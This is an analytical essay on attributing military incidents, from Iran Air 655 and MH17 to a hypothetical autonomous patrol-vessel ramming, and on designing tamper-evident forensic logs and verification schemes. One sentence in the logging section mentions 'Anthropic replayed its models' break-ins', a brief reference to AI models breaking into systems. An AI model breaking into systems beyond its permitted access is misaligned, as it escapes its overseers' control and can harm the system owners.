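A later commission avoided the question of motive. In 1916 the Dutch steamer *Tubantia* sank in the North Sea, and Germany and the Netherlands agreed after the First World War to investigate only the cause. Metal fragments found in the ship's lifeboats came from a numbered German torpedo, but according to German naval records, a submarine had fired that torpedo at a British ship ten days earlier. The International Commission of Inquiry (1922), which had a Swiss president, concluded that a German submarine had torpedoed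 the *Tubantia* and left open whether its commander had done so knowingly or by mistake. Germany paid compensation. A republic had by then replaced Germany's wartime government, which must have made the finding easier to accept.

### What the tapes showed about Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed the results, but the crew had to decide what kind of aircraft each one was. Because software helped the crew perceive the airliner, the case fits the loose definition of an AI-involved incident.

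Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, announced that the plane had been flying at more than 500 miles an hour, diving, and outside its normal air corridor. Within seven weeks the military's own investigation contradicted him. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that investigators found the plane had been flying below that speed, climbing, and inside the corridor.

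The decisive evidence was the ship's data tapes, which officers carried by hand to a naval laboratory under chain of custody, a documented record of who holds a piece of evidence. Engineers then reconstructed what the operators had done at their consoles and compared it with the operators' recollections. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes an operator who kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing steadily. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking the screen in front of him, and testified, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people."

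The investigators called in a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between the tapes and the testimony. The proposed explanation was "scenario fulfilment", in which people who already expect an attack reject information that doesn't fit. The crew had been told to expect trouble over the holiday weekend and had seen Iranian F-14 fighters at the same airfield. They were already under fire from boats, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide.

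The investigators could not establish why an operator saw a military code early in the flight. Aircraft send such codes in reply to a radio query, and this one, seen only once, probably led the crew to label the plane an F-14. The ship's main radar system held only the airliner's civilian code. The operator's equipment did not follow a moving target automatically, so he may have left it set to the airfield and picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The investigators found this explanation plausible but could not verify it.

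The tapes corrected the American account of the flight but did not settle who was to blame. Crowe, who reviewed the investigation that had contradicted him, wrote that "Iran must bear the principal responsibility" because its boats had started the fighting and it had let an airliner fly into the battle. Iran said the United States had shot the plane down on purpose, a charge the American investigators dismissed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

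Iran had immediately taken the case to ICAO, the UN's civil aviation organisation. *Security Council expresses 'deep distress' at downing of Iranian civilian plane* records that both governments promised to cooperate with ICAO's inquiry. ICAO's council asked for "all relevant facts and technical aspects" and did not ask its investigators to assign guilt. But when the report arrived in December, Iran wanted the council to condemn the United States, recognise an international crime and call for compensation. In March 1989 the council instead deplored the identification errors that led to the "accidental destruction" of the airliner, according to *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992).

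ICAO's investigators had relied heavily on the American report, which they received with hundreds of deletions. In its case against the United States at the International Court of Justice, the Islamic Republic of Iran (1990) complained that some deletions covered whole paragraphs about critical moments, and that ICAO could not or did not corroborate most of the American material. The Americans also lacked evidence. They had asked Iran for the airliner's flight recorders and wreckage but did not have them when they reported.

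Despite these objections, Iran relied on ICAO's report for most of the basic facts and noted that the United States had not disputed any of the report's conclusions. The two governments therefore agreed on much of what happened, including that the airliner was climbing inside its corridor and sending a civilian code. They disagreed about why the crew had fired. Iran rejected the finding that the operators had misread their displays, because the only source for it was the American report.

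The accuracy of the ship's sensor data made it harder for Iran to believe that a trained crew had missed what the data showed. The same could happen after the ramming. If A releases a log proving that its patrol vessel correctly identified B's ship, A's engineers may suspect a fault in the steering software, while B's admirals may take the log as proof that the ramming was ordered.

The dispute ended in a financial settlement in 1996. The International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* records American "deep regret" and a payment of $131.8 million, which also covered other claims. Of that, $61.8 million was for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, about $249,000 per victim. The agreement contains no finding on intent and, by its terms, sets no legal precedent. The two governments still described the payment differently. The State Department said that no American money would go to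 Iran's government, while Tehran announced a payment to Iran, according to The Independent's *Iran compensated for downing of plane*.

### Nine years without the flight recorders

In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 with 269 people on board. The plane had strayed hundreds of kilometres from its route between Alaska and Seoul and crossed Soviet territory twice. Moscow first said only that an intruder had flown on towards the Sea of Japan. It later admitted that its fighter had stopped the flight but insisted that the plane had been spying for the United States.

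ICAO investigated that autumn without the plane's recorders, so its experts could only work out which crew errors would have produced the known track. They thought the pilots might have left the autopilot on a fixed compass heading or entered the wrong starting position into the navigation system. Neither explanation ruled out the Soviet claim, because a spy plane pretending to be lost might have followed the same path.

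Soviet divers had recovered the recorders within about two months. In a secret memo that December, the defence minister and the head of the KGB advised against handing them over, arguing that each side could use the data to support its own view of the flight. Soviet ships meanwhile kept pretending to search. Boris Yeltsin published the memos in October 1992, the year he also admitted the military's part in the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. ICAO received the tapes in January 1993.

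The flight data showed that the plane had held a constant magnetic heading from soon after take-off until the missile hit, so the autopilot had never followed the programmed route. The voice recording captured ordinary conversation, with no sign that the pilots knew they were off course or had a fighter behind them. This was strong evidence against the spying theory, and it let ICAO choose between its two explanations. The plane's recordings could not show what Soviet commanders had believed, so ICAO needed the recordings of their communications with the fighter pilots, which Russia also supplied. ICAO concluded that the commanders had assumed the intruder was an American reconnaissance aircraft and had not done everything possible to identify it.

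The recorders would have been just as informative in 1983, but by 1993 a different government held them. Yeltsin had little reason to protect Soviet leaders' reputations and some reason to expose those leaders. Moscow has never compensated the families, so even a largely shared account of the facts did not bring a settlement.

### Findings the accused state rejected

On 26 March 2010 the South Korean warship *Cheonan* broke in two near the disputed sea border with North Korea, killing 46 sailors. South Korea investigated with 24 experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. Five days before their report was due, a trawler dredged up a torpedo's propeller and motor. The investigators said the parts matched drawings in a North Korean export brochure, and one part bore a handwritten Korean marking. They concluded a North Korean submarine had fired the torpedo.

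North Korea denied it the same day and demanded to send its own inspectors to examine the evidence. South Korea refused and pointed instead to the commission that supervises the Korean armistice. The refusal was understandable, since the inspectors would have come from the National Defence Commission, which headed the military under suspicion. But it let North Korea argue that the South had something to hide. Russia sent its own experts and never published their conclusions. In July the UN Security Council condemned the attack without saying who had carried it out.

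North and South Korea still have no shared account of the sinking. But South Korea's government had little doubt about the cause, and it cut off most trade with the North four days after the report. Its confidence about the cause damaged relations, which fits poorly with the idea that uncertainty itself does the harm.

Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 broke up over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. Separatist forces handed over the flight recorders in working order. The Dutch Safety Board, whose job does not include assigning blame, worked with representatives of several countries, including Russia. The cockpit microphones picked up a sound at slightly different times in the last 20 milliseconds of the recording. These differences helped to place an explosion just outside the cockpit, above and to the left. Metal fragments of a distinctive shape pointed to the warhead of a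 Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile.

The board's 2015 report gave a launch area of about 320 square kilometres and did not name the people who fired the missile. Russia still disputed the report. The missile's Russian manufacturer argued that the weapon was an older type of Buk, launched from a site that Russia said Ukraine controlled.

A separate criminal investigation by the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine traced the launcher to a Russian brigade based in Kursk. Russia objected that the team included Ukraine, which it considered a suspect, but excluded Russia. In July 2015, Russia had vetoed a proposed international tribunal. A Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in 2022, and ICAO's council held Russia responsible in May 2025. Russia rejected both decisions.

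The investigation in Syria began with Russian consent. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint team from the UN and the OPCW, the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, to identify who was using them in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for some attacks and Islamic State for others. On 4 April 2017 sarin, a nerve agent, killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The team compared samples from the attack with chemicals from Syria's former stockpile, which the government had surrendered to the OPCW, and found the same unusual impurities in both. It concluded that Syria's government was responsible.

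Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate two days before that report came out, and blocked two more attempts in November. Some of its criticisms had merit. The investigators had not visited the town, which they considered too dangerous, and they took no samples when they visited the airbase from which the aircraft had allegedly flown. But it would have been fairer to demand better fieldwork than to end the investigation. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, its successors promised to cooperate with the OPCW, another case of a new government opening what its predecessor had kept closed.

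### A missile with no joint inquiry

On 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew from Sirsa into Pakistan and landed near Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and hurt nobody. Two days later, India acknowledged the launch, blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, and announced an internal inquiry.

Pakistan asked for a joint investigation and published a list of questions. It asked why India had not called at once, whether the missile could destroy itself in flight, why a missile under maintenance was ready to launch, and whether India's armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been in control of it. India did not answer these questions publicly. In August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. Pakistan called India's inquiry inadequate and again asked for a joint investigation.

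India blamed a technical malfunction in March and human error in August. In 2024, in a case brought by one of the dismissed officers, the air force told an Indian court that the crew had left the missile's connectors attached to a junction box. Pakistan learned this from news reports.

The crisis passed without a shared account. Wallin and Reddie (2023), in *Time to Act*, mention fears at the time that Pakistan might respond in kind. It didn't, probably because the missile was unarmed, nobody had died, nothing followed it, and India had admitted ownership. The outcome fits Lebow's claim in *Accidentes y crisis* (1978) that genuine accidents very rarely develop into international crises. Relying on that pattern would be risky if the next missile hit a crowded town.

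### Which conditions mattered?

Agreeing to an inquiry in advance seems to help rivals accept its findings, but much less if one of them can later stop the work. Britain and Russia signed the terms of the Dogger Bank inquiry before anyone knew the result, and Britain would have found it embarrassing to reject a report it had asked for. Russia's vote for the Syrian investigation had no such effect. The Dogger Bank admirals needed only a majority and finished with a single report. The Syrian team needed the Security Council's permission to continue, so Russia could end the investigation as soon as the findings hurt its ally.

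A mandate limited to facts should also make findings easier to accept, since neither side has to admit fault. The *Tubantia* inquiry supports this, but the Dogger Bank commission held a named admiral responsible and still ended the dispute. The Dutch Safety Board avoided assigning blame and failed to persuade Russia. Once investigators have identified the missile and the area it came from, readers can infer who likely fired it.

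Swedish experts took part in the 2010 Cheonan investigation, but their neutrality made little difference to North Korea. Russia had its own admiral on the Dogger Bank commission, who could question witnesses and record a dissent, and this may have done more to win Russia's acceptance than the presence of a neutral Austrian. Giving the accused state a seat is risky, because a guilty state can use it to delay the inquiry or learn what the other side's sensors can do. A seat also doesn't guarantee acceptance, since Russia took part in the MH17 safety investigation and still rejected the result.

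A record can settle a dispute only if it covers the part that the governments dispute. For KAL 007, the original records were decisive only on why the plane had strayed. MH17's recorders survived and worked, but they could help establish only that something had exploded beside the aircraft, because the evidence of who fired was on the ground and held by another military. The Dogger Bank commissioners had no recordings.

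Compensation can end a dispute that the evidence has not resolved. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Iraq called it an "unfortunate and unintentional accident" and paid about $27.4 million for the deaths, or roughly $740,000 per sailor, according to figures Iran later cited to show how little it was being offered. American investigators never questioned the pilot, and the two governments disagreed about whether the ship had been in a war zone. But both opposed Iran and so wanted good relations with each other. The Indian missile crisis passed without such a payment.

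Whether the accused state admitted that the weapon was its own predicts the outcomes better than any of these conditions. Russia in 1904, Iraq in 1987, the United States in 1988 and India in 2022 all did so within days. They then had to argue only about cause and intent, and in such a dispute a government can express regret, blame an error and pay compensation. North Korea, Syria's government and Russia after MH17 denied any involvement, so accepting the central finding would have meant admitting both that they had killed people and that they had lied about it.

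This pattern comes from a handful of famous cases, and it doesn't prove that admitting ownership makes rivals agree. States may simply find it easier to admit to mistakes than to deliberate attacks, so the inquiries that failed may have been bound to fail anyway. KAL 007 also fits the pattern poorly, because Moscow admitted the shooting within a week and then hid the best evidence for nine years. Between friendly states, a dispute over whose weapon it was may do little harm. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Polish leaders soon said it had probably come from Ukrainian air defences, while Ukraine's president insisted it was Russian, but Poland went on arming Ukraine.

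The ramming is among the more hopeful cases because State A admitted from the start that the patrol vessel was its own. If the vessel had been unmarked and A had denied owning it, B would be closer to South Korea's position, holding pieces of a machine and trying to persuade others where it was built.

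## What would a log have to record, and how could a rival trust it?

State A and state B still have to settle why the patrol vessel turned and whether anyone meant it to. Most of the evidence is in the vessel's computers and at the control station ashore, and A controls both. A forensic log would help B only if it recorded what was needed to answer those questions and B could tell that nobody had rewritten it after the collision. Engineers can make rewriting detectable with well-understood mathematics. Choosing what to record is harder because they have to do it before they know what will go wrong.

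### What investigators would look for

| What the log should hold | What it would tell investigators about the ramming | Part of attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs, such as camera frames and radar returns | Whether the vessel's sensors picked up B's ship | Cause |
| Navigation and time sources, including raw satellite signals and motion sensors | Whether the vessel had its true position | Cause |
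| Exact versions of the software, AI model and settings | What was running, and who installed it | Cause, sometimes intent |
| Mode of autonomy at each moment | Whether an operator or a program was steering | Cause and intent |
| Orders and human approvals | Whether someone sent the vessel towards B's ship | Intent |
| The system's outputs, from object labels to rudder commands | Which step went wrong | Cause |
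| Status of the radio link | Whether the operator could have stepped in | Cause and intent |
| Faults and signs of interference | Whether something broke or an outsider was involved | Cause |
| The vessel's serial number and digital signature | Which vessel produced the log | Ownership |

Investigators would learn most by comparing these records. Suppose the camera frames clearly show B's ship. If the software labelled that patch of sea as empty, it failed to recognise the ship. If it labelled the ship correctly but still planned a path through it, the fault lies in the planning software or the instructions someone gave it. If the planned path was safe but the rudder swung the wrong way, the cause is probably mechanical.

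To replay the turn, as Anthropic replayed its models' break-ins, they would need the exact model and settings, and any random numbers the software drew. They may also need the same type of processor, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals.

Storing compressed video would be fairly easy. Four cameras recording at 5 megabits a second each would fill about 216 gigabytes a day, so a two-terabyte drive would hold about nine days of footage. But compression discards detail that the software may have reacted to, and uncompressed high-definition video from the same cameras would take up about 45 gigabytes a minute. A sensible compromise would be to keep compressed video of everything and uncompressed frames from only the last ten minutes, overwriting them continuously until a collision stops the recorder. However, if a vessel of several tonnes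 hit a small wooden boat, the impact might be too slight to stop the recorder, which would then overwrite the uncompressed frames of the incident.

### What existing recorders leave out

The oldest models for such a log are the flight recorder and its equivalent on ships, the voyage data recorder. More recent ones include UN rules for automated cars, a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, the EU AI Act, and a draft standard on AI logging from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

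| Standard | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Flight recorders | Flight measurements and cockpit sound | Camera images, in most cases; military aircraft |
| Voyage data recorders | Position, radar picture, rudder and engine orders, bridge sound | How software interpreted the radar picture; warships |
| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | Changes of control, emergencies, failures, software version | Sensor inputs |
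| IEEE 7001 | Levels of transparency for different audiences | Any duty to reach a particular level |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic event logs in high-risk systems | Purely military systems |
| Draft ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging of events chosen by risk | A set method of tamper evidence |

The voyage data recorder best suits the ramming case. Large commercial ships must carry one, and it records each rudder order and the rudder's actual response. Under the rules, manufacturers should also make tampering difficult and have the device record any attempt. But its designers assumed a crew, whose explanation for a turn could be picked up by microphones on the bridge. On an uncrewed vessel those microphones would pick up only machinery, and the conversation worth recording would take place in the control room ashore.

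A flight recorder can survive an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C and, if it sinks, send out sound pulses for 90 days. These features protect the data from a crash, but they protect it less well from a government that finds the recorder first, as the Soviet Union did with KAL 007.

Regulation 157, a vehicle rule from the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), requires the car's recorder to make an entry whenever the driver or the system gives up control, an emergency manoeuvre starts, or the car detects a collision. Each entry includes the reason, where there is one, and investigators must be able to identify the software version. These entries are good evidence of who was in control, but they would not show what the car's sensors detected. The regulation also requires "adequate protection against manipulation" but lets the manufacturer choose the method.

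The recorder's clock needs to be accurate only to within one second, in which a vessel at 30 knots covers about 15 metres. If the vessel's recorder were a second fast and the control station's a second slow, or the reverse, the logs could show events in the wrong order. An operator's command to correct a turn could appear to come before the turn, and might be mistaken for its cause.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They require every such vehicle to store safety data, and China and the United States both support them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The vehicle-rules database GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the new rule as UN Regulation 185 and notes late changes to its data-recording requirements. An earlier proposal, also listed there, would have required vehicles to record images from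 seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after. That may be enough for a car braking in traffic, but the patrol vessel could have left its planned route many minutes before it hit anything.

Two rivals accept recorders in driverless cars, which is mildly encouraging. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, says such recorders must also let authorised parties retrieve data securely and in a standard format. A standard format would help A and B too, since B's engineers could read a file without first learning how A's navy arranges its data. But national law determines who is authorised to retrieve a car's data, and no such law covers both A and B.

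IEEE 7001, published in 2021, describes levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several audiences, including accident investigators and lawyers. A navy could use it when writing a purchasing contract. The standard is voluntary, and whoever applies it chooses the level.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, explains that Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, so that companies can spot risks and monitor how the systems perform after sale. The most specific requirements are for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must include the start and end of each use, the inputs that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not require a navy to log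 a collision involving such a system. *The EU AI Act deadline has moved, but data lineage can't wait* (Dutton, 2026) reports that companies also have longer to prepare than they expected.

The ISO/IEC draft (2025) is meant to help companies carry out this duty. It covers most of what the investigators would want, including sensor data, outputs, decisions and outside conditions, but each organisation chooses which events to log based on its own risk assessment. According to the draft, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. Timestamps on log entries are recommended but not required, and organisations must work out for themselves how much protection their logs need against changes.

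The draft's definition of a handover of control would be very useful at sea because it treats the handover as two events, one controller letting go and another taking over. If A's log recorded both, it could show that the software took the helm three seconds after the operator let go. A log that recorded only "remote" or "autonomous" would not show that gap.

According to VDE, the draft also lets outsiders see logs only if they can guarantee to keep them confidential and delete them when they no longer need them. This would be awkward for rivals, because A would be unwise to count on B's intelligence services to delete A's radar data, even if they promised to.

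In June 2026 the ISO/IEC standard was still in final draft and a related European standard was still out for comment, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). BSI issued the British edition of the European draft, *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 28 May. The open-source project OpenTelemetry has developed shared conventions for recording the calls AI agents make to other programs when carrying out tasks. These conventions make logs easier to compare, but they do not stop an owner from editing one.

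Armed forces routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, according to *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024), an article by a German physicist who studies arms control. NATO's standard for drone video, STANAG 4609, allows a recording to include the time, the aircraft's position and the direction of the camera. The accompanying data includes a checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the data, which reveals transmission errors. The checksum would not reveal tampering by the recording's owner, because anyone who edits the data can calculate a new one.

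### Sealing a log before anyone needs it

Tamper evidence starts with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common version, always produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit gives a completely different one. A hash can therefore identify a file, but nobody can rebuild the file from it.

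A writes its own log, so B has to worry that A could prepare two versions in advance with the same fingerprint, one showing an order and one showing a malfunction. Finding such a pair by the best publicly known methods would take about 2^128 attempts, or roughly ten billion years for a computer making a billion trillion attempts every second.

The vessel can then chain its records together. It hashes the first record alone, then hashes each later record together with the previous record's fingerprint. If someone at A later changes the third record, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it.

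A could still change the third record, recalculate all the later fingerprints in a fraction of a second and present a chain with no visible flaw. To detect this, B needs somebody outside A's control to have received one of the original later fingerprints before the change, because the recalculated chain would not match it.

With a simple chain, A has to reveal a long run of records to prove that one of them is genuine. A Merkle tree avoids this. If there are eight records, the vessel hashes each one, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this step to get two hashes, then one, called the root. A deposits the root with a third party, such as a neutral government.

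After the ramming, A might want to reveal only record 3. A gives B that record and three hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. B hashes record 3 and combines the result with each of the three in that order. If the final hash matches the deposited root, record 3 was in the log when A made the deposit.

Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. A vessel that made one record a second would have about a million after 12 days, and A could prove that any one of them belonged to the log by revealing that record and 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes would total 640 bytes.

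B could work out the contents of a short record from its fingerprint. The entry for the mode of autonomy, for example, might have only two possible values, "remote" and "autonomous". B could hash both and see which one matched a fingerprint that A had revealed as part of a proof. To prevent this, the vessel should add a long random number, called a salt, to each record before hashing it. A would reveal the salt only when it revealed the record, so B could not test its guesses before then.

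The timing of deposits matters more than who holds them. If A deposits a root every hour and the ramming happens 50 minutes after the last deposit, the most important records are still unsealed, and A has ten minutes to change them before the next deposit. The vessel could broadcast its latest fingerprint by radio every second, which would come to less than three megabytes a day. B's ship could receive these fingerprints itself and so hold a seal on the log up to the moment of impact. Transmitting would reveal the vessel's position, but a patrol vessel openly asserting a claim to disputed waters has little reason to hide.

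The number and timing of deposits reveal information even if the hashes don't. If A made a deposit only when a vessel was at sea, a leak would reveal how many vessels were out and when. A could avoid this by depositing a root for every vessel, including those in port, at fixed times.

### Clocks, keys and chips

A deposited root proves that a record existed by a certain time, but not that the record was new. A could have written a convincing malfunction story weeks earlier and deposited it on the day of the attack. To rule this out, the vessel can log a number that nobody could have known in advance, such as one from a public service that publishes new random numbers at regular intervals. B's ship could also broadcast a random number as the vessel approached. A record containing either number must have been made after that number was released and before the root was deposited.

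The vessel's clock needs protection too. Many machines take the time from navigation satellites, so someone who sends a false position may also shift the clock. A second onboard clock that doesn't depend on satellites would reveal a sudden jump, which would be evidence of interference.

B also has to know that the log came from this vessel, and can check this with a digital signature. The vessel signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Before the vessel goes to sea, A registers its public key with the third party. The private key should stay inside a chip that signs records but never releases the key, because anyone with a copy could sign a false log in the vessel's name.

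Rivals will probably find the hardware harder to trust than the mathematics. If A makes the chip, it can keep a copy of the key. If B makes it, A will suspect a hidden transmitter. A could build 20 recorders to the same design and let B choose five at random to take apart. If A had rigged ten of them, B would have a 98% chance of picking at least one rigged recorder, assuming its engineers would recognise it. If A had rigged only one, B's chance would fall to 25%. Random inspection is therefore good at catching widespread cheating, but A would need a rigged recorder on only one vessel to stage a ramming.

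Signatures can also become unreliable if someone steals the key, or if a mathematical advance makes it possible to forge signatures that were secure when the vessel made them. A root that a third party received at the time would still be good evidence as long as the hash function remained sound, so A and B would be wise to use two different hash functions from the beginning.

### The Gubrud and Altmann proposal

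The best-known plan for using sealed records in arms control is in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann 2013). This was a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want to ban autonomous weapons. The plan was meant to verify that a human had decided on each attack. Inspecting the weapon wouldn't settle this, because converting a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one might be as simple as "throwing a (software) switch". States would also refuse to show their code, and even if they agreed, they could install a different version after the inspectors left.

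Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking attacks afterwards. The operator's console would save what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It would also save codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, perhaps from physical keys needed to operate the weapon. The state would keep this record, and a sealed device would store only the record's hash and the time of the command to attack. Gubrud and Altmann called the device a "glass box" because its design would be public. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would periodically collect the hashes.

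A second glass box, on the weapon, would detect the shot and record the time. The console would send its hash to the weapon right after the attack, to show that the two had been in contact. If the shot came before the command, the command could not have caused it. Comparing the two times requires better clocks than Regulation 157 does, since a command may take only a fraction of a second to reach the weapon.

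Altmann updated the plan in 2024. The treaty organisation would ask for the original records some months after an attack, when they could no longer help an enemy on the battlefield. It could choose attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones, for example when a weapon had reacted faster than a person could or a swarm had split into more groups than the available operators could control. A weapon that destroys itself on impact would send its data to the control station just before the attack.

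The records could reveal that people were approving attacks without properly considering them. If four operators approved 200 attacks in ten minutes, each attack got an average of 12 seconds of one person's attention. The treaty organisation would have to decide whether that was enough, but it could base the decision on a measured figure. A state could still fake human control by filming an officer at a console while software issued the commands. The officers' codes prove that somebody used their keys, but not who it was.

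Altmann calls the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of the weapons and thinks the main obstacle is political. He is probably right about the cost of calculating hashes, which ordinary computers do constantly. But he also writes that researchers still need to study how states might cheat and how to stop them, so it is too early to conclude that only political will is missing.

The 2013 plan would need changes before it could help with the ramming. The glass boxes respond to an attack command or a shot, and A's vessel fired nothing. A recorder that ran all the time would fill this gap. A more basic problem is that the plan has a state show that a human command existed by producing it, while A wants to show that no command existed. A's records can't prove that unless B knows they are complete.

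A could prove part of this. If the vessel numbers its records and makes one every second whether or not anything happens, A can reveal every record from the ten minutes before the collision, and B can check that none is missing and none contains an order. B would then know that the sealed log holds no order from those ten minutes, but it could not rule out orders that were never logged.

Altmann suggests that states could use sealed records as a confidence-building measure before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. This version is more realistic for A and B because they could begin with patrol vessels in one stretch of water and leave out the rest of their forces.

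### What an authentic log cannot show

An authentic log can still be wrong, for example if someone spoofed the vessel's position. Investigators would be more likely to notice if the vessel also recorded the strength and direction of the satellite signals. Real signals come from satellites spread across the sky, so signals that all arrive from one direction suggest that a single transmitter is sending counterfeits. Radar measurements of the distance to a known headland would also help. Even convincing evidence of false signals would not show who sent them.

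Software can also leave out the most important event by accident, because many recorders make an entry only when the system detects something. If the vessel's software mistook B's ship for waves, it would not have recorded an encounter. The raw sensor data therefore matters more than a list of events, but it is also what A will least want to share.

A could secretly keep a second log, doctored to show a steering fault, alongside the honest one. If it deposited a root from each log every hour, it could reveal whichever log suited it after the ramming. The third party can prevent this by accepting only one root per registered vessel for each period. B should also receive a copy of every root, in case A persuades the third party to replace one. But these rules do not help if A deposits only the doctored log's roots from the start and keeps the honest log hidden.

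A could also stage the inputs. The signing chip signs whatever data reaches it, so A could connect the recorder to a simulator and produce a signed log of a collision caused by a software error. Moving the signing chip into the camera makes this harder, but A could still point the camera at a screen. B's best protection is its own evidence. A's log has to match the video from B's crew, B's radar track and the random number B's ship broadcast, and A can't know in advance exactly how B's helmsman will react. The vessel's private data is easier to invent, because B can check where the vessel was at each second but has no independent record of how the software interpreted the camera images.

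The collision may destroy the recorder. Voyage data recorders keep one copy of their data in a capsule that floats free when a ship sinks, and an uncrewed vessel could carry something similar. The vessel could also transmit its most important records ashore. If it transmitted only fingerprints and the log was lost when it sank, A and B would have no data to check against them. A remote wipe like the MQ-9's could cause the same problem, but a navy would want that option for a vessel that B might capture. The designers would need to store the secrets separately from the log so that the crew ashore could erase the secrets and keep the log.

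Intent is the hardest thing to capture, because much of the evidence for it never enters the machine. The log might record that a technician loaded a route through B's position at 06:14, but not whether the technician had misread a chart or had been told to do it by an admiral over the telephone. A could record the control room and require officers to sign their orders, as Gubrud and Altmann suggest, but an officer planning to ram a foreign ship would give the order somewhere it wouldn't be recorded.

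The vessel's settings can contain evidence that its orders don't. If someone at headquarters had reduced its minimum distance from foreign ships from 500 metres to 50 a week before the collision, a sealed log would preserve the change and show who approved it. That would suggest that A meant to intimidate the other ship and hit it by accident, which A might find almost as embarrassing as an attack. A would also have a good reason to claim that the recorder had failed.

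## Would rivals open their logs to a joint investigation?

State A probably wouldn't give state B the whole log, because the records that best explain why A's patrol vessel turned would also be the most useful to B's navy in a war. Radar returns would show how far away the vessel first detected B's ship, and camera frames would show what it misses in glare or darkness. If the software mistook the ship's hull for waves, B could design boats that cause the same mistake and sail them past A's whole fleet.

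### When openness becomes dangerous

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) traces many failures of arms control to a problem with inspections. They have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but if they reveal too much, the inspecting state may gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. When one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they can't make a deal, even if both would be better off with one.

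This example uses invented numbers to illustrate their model. Suppose a state that arms in secret has a 10% chance of finishing a new weapon before the next inspection. The state would gain 10 units from the weapon and lose 0.2 by making the attempt, so cheating gains it 0.8 units on average before any penalty for exposure. If exposure would lose it 2 units, the chance of exposure must be at least 40% to deter cheating. A finished weapon is always detected, which accounts for 10 percentage points, so inspectors must catch about a third of the unfinished attempts. If they can do that only by touring bases that the state's rival would bomb in a war, the deal fails.

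Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited construction of their largest warships, because spies could count those ships without inspections.

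The model needs adjusting before it can be applied to logs. In the model, inspectors may miss a cheat but never suspect an innocent state. The ramming may have brought suspicion on an innocent A, which would then have a reason to open its log that innocent states in the model lack, namely to clear itself. A log also covers only one vessel on one day, while inspectors may return to a base for years.

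Coe and Vaynman write that the danger depends on which other secrets are "colocated" with what is being inspected. B has already tracked the vessel's position and speed, so A loses little by releasing those records, but they don't explain the turn. The mode of autonomy and the operator's commands are good evidence of intent and reveal almost nothing about the radar, though they would show how closely A supervises its vessels. The camera frames and the AI model would explain the most about the cause but are also the most sensitive.

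Some of these secrets lose their value quickly. Once A has repaired a software fault, images of the fault are less useful to an attacker, but the radar's range stays sensitive until A replaces the radar, which may take decades.

### Chinese and American attitudes to inspection

*China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Zhao, 2022) reviews Chinese thinking and practice using public sources. Chinese strategists have generally argued that political trust should precede intrusive inspections. They also worry that openness helps the stronger side, since a weaker military relies more on secrecy about what weapons it has and where they are. During the test-ban negotiations of the 1990s, China pushed for a high barrier to on-site inspections, which is partly why an inspection needs 30 of 51 votes rather than a simple majority of 26. China does accept international inspections of its chemical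 industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose rules bind every member.

China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 did not promise much more openness. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, expects the white paper to disappoint readers who wanted more detail about China's nuclear forces, but adds that an end to Chinese secrecy might signal a less defensive posture. Mokry (2026) argues in *China’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* that China wants to shape future rules, including those for AI. China could well want to write rules for military AI without showing anyone its own systems.

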